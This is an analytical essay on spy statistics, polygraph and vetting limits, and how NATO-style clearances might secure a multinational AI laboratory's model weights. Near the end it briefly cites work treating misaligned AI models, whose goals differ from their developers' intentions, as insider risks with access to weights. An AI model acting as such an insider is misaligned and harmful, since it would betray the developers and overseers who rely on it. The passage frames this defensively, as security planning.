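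Cuba did sometimes place people deliberately. It recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she recruited her friend Ana Montes, who became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Cuban intelligence also told Kendall Myers to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, and he and his wife spied for three decades. Planted agents seem to be rare among the 209, but these were unusually successful.

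Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 Americans, and loyalty to another country or cause for 52. Another 27 acted mainly out of resentment, usually about their jobs. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. Threats were more common in the recent European cases, though the evidence for them is mostly the word of the accused. The small American number doesn't make questions about blackmail pointless, because those questions may have kept some vulnerable people out of sensitive posts.

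Of the 207 people whose first contact the researchers could establish, 120 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the rest, friends recruited 22 and relatives eight. The briefings that NATO gives its staff about foreign recruiters would do little to stop a volunteer. However, volunteers may be easier to catch than recruits, since they have to approach strangers and the FBI watches the embassies they are most likely to approach. FBI agents also pose as foreign intelligence officers. One wrote as "Vladimir" to Robert Hoffman, a retired navy technician whom a real Russian officer might never have found, and Hoffman left secrets about American submarines in a hollow tree for the FBI to collect.

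Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the detection methods that public sources mention. Herbig warns that the authorities often conceal how they found a spy and may falsify the account. Her examples of methods besides surveillance and tips include captured documents, suspicious polygraph results and police searches for unrelated crimes, but not the routine renewal of a clearance. Likewise, no renewal is known to have exposed any of the spies at NATO headquarters.

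### The European figures

Earlier research on spies had mostly examined single cases, many of them American or British. To help fill this gap, Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 62 people involved in espionage cases between 2010 and 2021, and courts convicted 42 of them, according to the agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Jonsson's *Espionage by Europeans* (2024) analysed the convictions and found that most of the spies were middle-aged men and that most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies.

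A later edition, by Lindskog and colleagues, covers 70 convicted spies in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024, using court cases, other open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists. Russia was behind two-thirds of the cases and China behind six, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI*. The spies were 21 to 82 years old, and almost all were men. Holmgren notes in *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet* that nearly half were traditional insiders with authorised access to classified information.

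The share of insiders is therefore lower than the two-thirds of American spies who held a clearance, and vetting officers would never have met many of the others. Of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1989, 29 held no clearance. Some had an accomplice who did, and others passed on material that was never classified. The change is partly because American prosecutors now bring more cases over leaks, illegal exports and unregistered work for foreign governments.

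*Russia's low-level agents*, a study published through Leiden University, has data on 145 of the helpers Russia has used for small jobs in Europe since 2022. Including such people in a list of spies makes insiders look less important than they are.

The European figures also depend on where prosecutors are active. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, reports from the Swedish data that nearly two-thirds of the 2010–2021 incidents were in the Baltic states and Poland. Breached.Company's unofficial summary of the later edition says that historical and cultural ties to Russia play a larger role in motivating spies in eastern Europe, while money or personal dissatisfaction plays a larger role in western Europe. If that is right, the typical European spy in the data would look different with as many spies caught in Germany or Belgium as in Estonia.

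### What the databases cannot count

Jonsson calls the known cases "the tip of an iceberg", and Røseth, a researcher interviewed in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, says much the same. The hidden cases probably differ from the known ones, because a trained agent who takes no money and meets a handler abroad twice a year is harder to catch than a sailor who telephones an embassy. Planted agents may therefore make up a larger share of all spies than of convicted ones.

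Another problem is that nobody counts the people whom vetting turned away or deterred. Suppose that 100 people apply to a ministry in order to spy on it, vetting rejects 95, and the ministry eventually catches two of the five who got in. A database will show two planted agents. It would show the same two if only five had applied and vetting had rejected none of them, so the count can be the same whether vetting works very well or is useless.

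Most known spies turned after they were cleared, so even a perfect first check would have missed most of them. This doesn't mean that the first check is a waste of money, because the finding doesn't measure how much spying the check prevents. The only direct way to measure that would be to hire some applicants whom vetting had rejected and see what they did, which no government would allow. Comparing countries with strict and lax vetting would be safer, but the results would depend on how hard each country looked for spies.

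### Ten spies among ten thousand

Even a good test has problems when it is used to find a very small number of people. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the National Research Council whether polygraph tests could identify spies among its staff. The council's committee gave its answer in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

A polygraph measures responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The committee concluded that the test can separate lies from truth much better than chance when examiners ask about a specific event, such as a theft. Security screening is harder because the questions are general and the examiners don't know what a person may be hiding.

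The committee imagined an agency with 10,000 staff, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research would justify. Examiners can set such a test to be more or less suspicious, with these results:

| | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal staff who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
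| Share of those failing who are spies | 8 of 1,606, or 0.5% | 2 of 41, or 5% |

The suspicious setting catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the loyal staff. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, even 16 per cent of them is a very large group. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is the share of all staff who are spies and fail, divided by the share of all staff who fail:

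(0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.16) = 0.005

An employee has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy before taking the test. Failing it raises that chance to about one in 200, which justifies a closer look but not a dismissal. Half of the people who fail would be spies only if the test flagged eight loyal people instead of 1,598, or about 200 times fewer.

The lenient setting gives the right answer for 9,953 of the 10,000 people, but an agency that tested nobody and trusted everyone would be right about 9,990. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a test for something so rare.

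The real problem is probably worse than the example. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) explains that the committee assumed none of the spies had learned to beat the test, but Cuba gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraphs before they began their government careers. One spy per 1,000 staff is also a high rate. With only one spy among the 10,000, the suspicious setting would still flag about 1,600 loyal people.

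Polygraphs sometimes help. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine test in October 1995. Investigators then looked into his travel and finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. The committee also thought testing could deter some people and lead others to confess, because they believe the machine works. But it warned that managers who share this belief could relax their other precautions.

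A National Academies committee recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph test only as a reason to investigate. Its chairman called the polygraph "a blunt instrument" in the Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The Energy Department later limited testing mainly to staff it had a specific reason to test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, this cut the number of employees subject to testing from an estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

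The same arithmetic applies to the warning signs that vetting officers look for. Herbig found reports of debt trouble before the spying began in 68 of the 209 cases, about a third. If a third of the ten spies in the imaginary agency are in debt, and so are a tenth of the loyal staff, an officer who investigated everyone in debt would have about 1,000 files to read, three of them on spies. Debt is worth asking about, but an agency that rejected everyone in debt would lose many loyal people for each spy it kept out.

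### Checking people all the time

If most spies turn after they are cleared, governments need to notice changes in people they already trust. The recent European cases showed that clearance renewals are too infrequent for this. Herbig's figures also suggest this, because 153 of the 209 people she studied either never passed anything on or spied for less than five years, and a NATO Secret clearance can last ten.

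The United States has been replacing periodic renewal with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for the names of cleared people and alert an official when something new appears. The main advantage is that an arrest or an unpaid debt can come to light within days or weeks instead of years, while the person may still be looking for a way out of trouble. An employer who offers help at that point might prevent espionage.

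The number of alerts such a programme produces would be a weak measure of its success against spies. Nearly all alerts will concern loyal people, for the same reason that nearly everyone who fails the polygraph is loyal. They may still be useful, since a drink-driving arrest or a bankruptcy can matter to an employer for other reasons. To judge the programme's effect on espionage, a government would need to know how many spies the alerts exposed, and how many of those it would otherwise have caught later or missed.

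Computer checks would find little on some spies. Kendall Myers took no payment, and he often memorised documents or took notes instead of removing them. Bishop, who had to report his foreign contacts, changed his lover's name on the form to a man's. Money would have been a better clue in the 44 cases where people showed unexplained wealth while spying, though careful cash spending might not appear in any financial record.

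Records also leave out what colleagues know. Aaron Alexis, a defence contractor's employee, had passed repeated background investigations before he shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. In the month before the shooting, he spoke to medical and security staff about his mental health. A database of debts and convictions would not have contained those conversations, and someone would have had to decide that they mattered.

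Continuous vetting would be harder to run for NATO's international staff. Daily searches of British records would not show a loan the invented British analyst took out in Brussels or a complaint to the Belgian police. Belgium would have to search its own records regularly and send the results to Britain, which goes well beyond the help members now give one another with individual enquiries.

An employer can more easily watch what people do with documents. Herbig cites a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared American spies with people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. It found that many in both groups had done things on their employers' systems that could have alerted the organisation, and that employers often ignored or failed to detect broken rules. The researchers already knew who was guilty, which makes warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.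 But copying hundreds of files unrelated to one's job is much rarer among loyal staff than being in debt, so flagging it would waste less of investigators' time than flagging debt.

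## What NATO-style vetting could guarantee for a multinational AI laboratory

Seven European governments launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. All seven (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) belong to NATO, so they already accept one another's security clearances for NATO documents. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners committed 800 million euros over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, and that the laboratory will recruit its own researchers.

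The founders favour open science, but their launch statement did not settle whether the laboratory would publish its models' weights. That decision matters more than any vetting rule, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. An open laboratory would have to protect only its unfinished work, while one that kept its weights secret would have to decide whom to trust with them. NATO's arrangement, in which each state clears its own people, is the obvious one to copy in that case.

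### What the proposals say about staff

The fullest staff rules come from a proposal for something much larger than EFAI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory for the most advanced AI, which a treaty would ban everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do.) The scientists would pass strict background checks, work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign secrecy agreements that a court could enforce with prison, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

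These rules leave open who would investigate the scientists and which country's court would imprison them. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, so it is a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues to cite as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. One of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who got in through mutual recognition, because the Americans accepted his British clearance. He is probably the closest precedent for a spy in a multinational AI laboratory.

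Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may weaken security. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same consortium, proposes clearances and strict access rules, but also hiring researchers "from around the world". These aims conflict unless someone can vet researchers whose own governments will not help.

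Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes how an equivalent for AI might work. The Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would found it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and private companies would build the models under contract.

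Forethought acknowledges that a project with more participants could be harder to secure than a purely American one, but it sets no rule for vetting staff. Its most specific safeguards are against the founders. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The leaders of every founding state could also shut down the data centres remotely, in case the United States tried to take them over. A contractor's employees would still run the model every day, and the weights have to be unlocked for that.

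Other proposals leave out both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized powers and cites as precedents the aircraft maker Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Capability club*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, suggests joint research between the European Union and countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Such a club would extend well beyond NATO's clearance system. Public AI (2025) proposed an "Airbus for AI" on open infrastructure, which would avoid much of the vetting problem by having fewer secrets.

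### How a laboratory differs from NATO

Rainer Rupp photographed NATO papers for more than ten years without exhausting the alliance's secrets, but a laboratory could lose a model's weights in a single theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. NATO can change its codes and rewrite its plans after a leak, but someone who steals a model still has it after the laboratory trains a better one.

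Weights do have one advantage over paper, which is that their size makes them slow to copy. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the only connection out of the room carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days, while a phone can copy a NATO paper in seconds. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit of this kind as a barrier that should hold even if other defences fail.

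The methods used to build a model are harder to protect than the model itself. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a competitor who learned a year's worth of new methods could do the same work with about a third of the computing power. Researchers carry these methods in their heads and can leak them in conversation, so limits on data traffic can't prevent such leaks. Vetting therefore matters more for people who know the methods than for people who can only run the model.

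Unlike NATO, a laboratory would also need people from outside its member states, whom no founder can easily vet. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website, claims that countries other than the United States and China together have most of the world's top researchers. The post argues for a joint project, so its claim needs some caution. It also matters whether "have" refers to researchers' passports or their workplaces, since many move abroad. Even if the claim is right, many of those countries would not be founders.

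Suppose EFAI has adopted NATO's rules, and an Indian researcher who has worked in Paris for six years applies for a job there. France would probably have to clear her, because India is not a founder. French records would cover only those six years. France could ask India about the earlier years, but the Indian government would then learn that one of its citizens was about to work near a valuable secret. NATO faces this problem only occasionally, but a laboratory that recruited the best researchers would face it constantly.

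The laboratory's founding countries may also want the model for themselves. A NATO member has little reason to steal the alliance's papers because it receives most of them, and the spies at NATO headquarters worked for outsiders. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, is different because sole possession is so valuable. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot*, a commentary on national AI strategy, that a country wanting real independence has to compete at the frontier itself. In October 2026 Canada bought a stake in the AI company Cohere for 1.6 billion Canadian dollars. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying that the country would not wait for people it did not know or trust to decide the future of AI. A founder that thinks this way about Washington may eventually think the same about its partners in the laboratory.

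NATO allies have often protected themselves against a doubtful member by sending it less information, but this would not work for a jointly trained model. Originator control depends on each secret coming from one state, which can refuse to share it. The model's weights combine all the founders' data, computing power and ideas, so no founder can take back its part, and each could withhold only its future contributions. Dividing the weights among the founders is the nearest substitute, although it protects the finished model rather than each state's contribution.

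### Can staff cleared by their own states be trusted?

The argument for copying NATO is that each state knows its own people best, so the laboratory can trust anyone whose state has cleared them. That conclusion needs all of these assumptions:

- States vet their people honestly.
- Their standards match.
- Past conduct predicts future loyalty.
- No spy works in an office that grants clearances.
- States share their doubts about people.
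- The laboratory can act on a doubt once it hears of one.

NATO members have usually had a good reason to vet honestly, because a Russian agent in a ministry harms that ministry's own country first. A founding state of the laboratory would have the same reason to screen out outside spies, but not to screen out its own agents if it wanted the weights for itself. It could then clear one of those agents and send a confirmation that looked like any other. The other founding states' vetting officers could not detect this, however careful they were.

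Differences in standards are easier to fix. A NATO Secret clearance can last ten years. Thiergart and colleagues would instead sort staff into five levels of sensitivity and screen them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. All staff would fill in a questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the form Americans complete for a government clearance, and people at the top two levels would also have interviews. Ten states could probably agree on such rules for 1,000 people, but NATO could hardly do so for every official who reads a Secret paper.

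Past conduct is a weak guide to later loyalty, because two-thirds of the American spies in Herbig's study already held a clearance when they began spying. A 25-year-old researcher also has only seven adult years to examine. But some dangers are visible when someone joins, and governments can see more of them than employers can. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and previous jobs. Government investigators also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and lying to them can be a crime.

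Gekker and colleagues give two examples of why laboratories need such checks. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote computing jobs in the United States, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The North Korean example is stronger, because a government that checks birth and police records should notice a false identity. The engineer's conviction shows that insiders steal AI secrets, but it doesn't show that a clearance would have kept him out.

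Each state that can certify staff for the others adds to the risk that at least one vetting office employs a spy. Herman Simm ran Estonia's clearance system while he was working for Russia. If each of ten such offices had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of employing someone like him, the chance that at least one did would be 18 per cent.

States also have reasons not to share their doubts. A government that reports a worry about its best scientist may lose an influential post in the laboratory and may reveal how it learned of the problem. If the laboratory copied NATO's rules, states would not have to report refusals, so a rejected applicant with two nationalities could apply again through the other state.

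The laboratory could block a person's access the same day a doubt arose, but punishment would be harder. Britain and the United States had to decide which of them would try Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, and after a theft from a laboratory with ten founders, several could claim the right to try the suspect. The founders could settle this in advance by giving the host country's courts jurisdiction over theft from the laboratory and promising to extradite suspects. EFAI will be a company, so its staff would probably not have the official immunity that can complicate a case at NATO headquarters.

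Parent states could also abuse their power over clearances. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working for American AI projects in order to bring the United States into a joint project. A founding state that cleared its own nationals could similarly threaten to withdraw the clearances of 100 of the laboratory's researchers during a dispute. The risk is smaller for NATO because most of its staff work is easier to reassign than a specialist's research.

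### Loyalty to the state or to the project

Even if all six assumptions held, a clearance would certify loyalty to the state that issued it, not to the project. NATO already has this problem with allies whose leaders are close to Moscow.

Even in a laboratory shared by friendly democracies, a minister might order a cleared researcher to bring the laboratory's methods home, believing that this was a duty to the voters. The researcher might agree. Neither would need the debts, resentment or foreign handler that vetting officers look for.

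An oath to the project would help only with people who take oaths seriously. Employment rules might do more. Researchers with permanent contracts at the laboratory, which EFAI would allow because the laboratory would do its own recruiting, depend less on their governments than officials on loan do. The founders could also agree that no government may instruct the staff and that the staff must report any attempt. This would give a reluctant researcher a reason to refuse, although a government can still put pressure on someone whose family lives in their home country.

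### An invented laboratory of 1,000 people

A simple example shows how much the weakest vetting system matters. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 100 from each of ten states, and all of them can reach the weights. Staff from nine of the states each have a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of becoming a spy. For staff from the tenth, the chance is 1 in 1,000, perhaps because its vetting is poor or a hostile service recruits more actively there. The laboratory replaces anyone who leaves with someone from the same state who carries the same risk.

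All these numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true rates. The nine careful states contribute 900 people for five years, or 4,500 person-years, and the tenth contributes 500. The chance that nobody becomes a spy is the chance of staying loyal for one year, multiplied by itself once for every person-year:

(1 − 1/20,000)^4,500 × (1 − 1/1,000)^500 = 0.799 × 0.606 = 0.484

The chance of at least one spy in five years is therefore about 52 per cent. The table compares this with the chance if the laboratory or its founders made different choices.

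| Situation | Average number of spies with access over five years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has access; the tenth state is weak | 0.725 | 52% |
| The nine careful states halve their risk | 0.61 | 46% |
| The tenth state matches the other nine | 0.25 | 22% |
| Vetting stays as it was, but only 100 staff (ten per state) have access | 0.07 | 7% |
| The tenth state matches the rest and only 100 staff have access | 0.025 | 2.5% |

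The tenth state accounts for a tenth of the staff but more than two-thirds of the risk, so better vetting in the other nine achieves little, however much they spend on it. Bringing the tenth state up to their level cuts the chance by more than half, but the laboratory would need that state's cooperation. The laboratory can cut the chance further on its own by giving fewer people access.

The 7 per cent figure assumes that the 100 people with access are no more dangerous than their colleagues. That may be too optimistic, because someone sent by a foreign service to steal the weights would apply for those posts. The laboratory should therefore check these 100 people more carefully than the rest.

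The calculation also assumes that people decide to spy independently of one another. This is reasonable for people who sell secrets because of private debts, but wrong when a state sends agents or a spy recruits a friend, as Marta Rita Velazquez recruited Ana Montes for Cuba.

If spies from the tenth state always come in pairs, but the average number of spies stays the same, the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 staff with access falls from 52 to 38 per cent, because the same number of spies arrives on fewer occasions. But the chance of two spies at once among the 100 people near the weights rises tenfold, from about 0.25 per cent if spies act independently to 2.5 per cent. A rule that requires two people to approve any copying is therefore much weaker against a state than against dishonest individuals.

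### What has followed RAND's 2024 report

RAND's report described five security levels, each meant to protect weights against a stronger class of attacker. No later publication has replaced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, describe their 2026 work on methods as an extension of it. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard based on its highest level, Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the strongest states.

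The highest level of security probably needs a government's help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without such help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough, and describe their staff levels as the closest a private company can come to a government clearance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American programme with personnel security as one of its five areas of work.

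Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues think it would take at least five years, which means 2031 at the earliest if work began when they published in July 2026. Five years seems the safer estimate for a multinational laboratory, which would also have to negotiate a treaty and build an organisation.

Most of this work assumes one company and one government. In a multinational laboratory, the host government would most likely guard the site, watch for spies and run the secure buildings. Its security service would learn a great deal about every other founder's researchers and would be closest to the weights. A neutral host such as Singapore would reduce the rivalry between founders, but its security service would be in the same position.

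### Comparing the remedies

The founders could add several safeguards to national clearances. The percentages in the table come from the invented laboratory.

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A common vetting office | Raises the weakest state's standard; at best, cuts 52% to 22% | Depends on records from the states it checks |
| A right to refuse a person | Lets founders act on a suspicion they cannot prove | Retaliation, and unfairness to some nationalities |
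| Shared adverse information | Stops a rejected person from applying through another state | Loss of privacy; may expose a service's sources |
| Continuous checks | Finds people who change after hiring | Mostly flags loyal staff; may come too late |
| Two-person approval | Forces a thief to find an accomplice; at best, cuts 7% to 0.25% | Slows work; fails if one state has two agents |
| Few people near the weights | Cuts 52% to 7% | Researchers cannot examine the model freely |

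A common vetting office is much more realistic for a laboratory than it was for NATO in 1952. It would vet about 1,000 people who had chosen to apply, and it would have no existing national officials to judge. It could interview every applicant, call former colleagues and examine finances to one standard, while national services answered specific questions from their files. Applicants from outside the founding states would go through the same process. But the office could do little if a founding state lied about its own people.

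A right to refuse would give the other founders some protection against such a government. But they would have to use it, and in 2008 the NATO allies kept quiet when a graduate of the KGB's academy chaired their committee on intelligence. A refusal is less insulting if it covers only access to the weights and leaves the person free to work elsewhere in the laboratory. Founders might still refuse each other's staff in revenge, or turn away anyone whose parents came from an unpopular country. A small panel drawn from several states could make both abuses harder by hearing the reasons for a refusal in private and ruling on it.

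Sharing adverse information is the easiest remedy. Founders could begin by reporting every refusal or withdrawal of a clearance to the common office, without giving reasons. The office could then ask the person about it directly. This would close the gap for people with two nationalities without requiring any service to hand over a file.

Continuous checks are probably worth less to a laboratory than to NATO. If NATO catches a spy after two years, it saves the papers the spy would have taken in the third. A spy in a laboratory might copy the weights in the first week, and learning about the spy's debts a month later would be too late to prevent the theft. The checks become more useful if the laboratory also limits how fast data can leave. In the example of the slow connection, investigators would have up to 93 days to notice the copying and stop it.

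False alarms would also do more harm in a laboratory than in a ministry. Nearly everyone such a test flags is loyal, as the polygraph figures showed. A ministry can move an official to other work while it investigates, but suspending a leading researcher might stop a whole project, and researchers who resented it could easily find jobs elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules slow research and make an organisation less attractive to talented people.

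Two-person approval works best when the two people come from different states. A founding state with two agents in the laboratory could then not get an action approved unless it had also recruited a researcher from another country. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people in the most sensitive areas and two authorisations for critical operations on the model, but they wrote for a single organisation, so they did not have to consider rival founders. The rule would slow the laboratory down, especially at night, when it would have to keep people of several nationalities on duty.

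Keeping most staff away from the weights is the best of these remedies, and RAND's 2024 report made it a priority. Researchers can send many of their questions to a model through a controlled system that doesn't let them copy it. Some work, such as studying a model's internal calculations, requires the weights, and the people who do it would have to share a small number of protected machines. The founders might also insist on equal national shares of these posts, which would give the weak state's people access to the weights for political reasons.

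The laboratory would also need to count AI models as potential insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the idea of insider risk to models whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, so replacing researchers with AI systems would not necessarily reduce the number of insiders with access to the weights.

Protecting the methods would be the most expensive task. At the highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody could work remotely on protected methods or belong to more than one of the top compartments. The laboratory would restrict travel and might house staff on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see the separate compartments as the main defence against agents planted by a state, and the use of cleared staff as a more direct but still imperfect defence. The experts they consulted agreed that such measures cost a lot but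 disagreed about whether they were worth it. A multinational laboratory would find them especially hard to accept, because its purpose is to let researchers from different countries learn from one another.

Experts do not seem to regard better vetting as the first priority. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible security improvements. Government-style background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and were not among the ten most important measures, which included special hardware to protect weights. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services. The ranking still makes sense, because hardware that blocks the release of weights works even against a spy whom everyone trusts.

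Safeguards against spies can also conflict with safeguards against founders. Forethought wants to spread the data centres across several countries so that no founder can seize the project. Thiergart and colleagues want each protected set of machines with access to the weights to stay in one building, and would move large amounts of data between buildings only on encrypted physical media. They warn that this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. If they are right, the founders would have to train each model in one country, whose government could seize the machines, or accept connections between countries that a foreign intelligence service might be able to tap.
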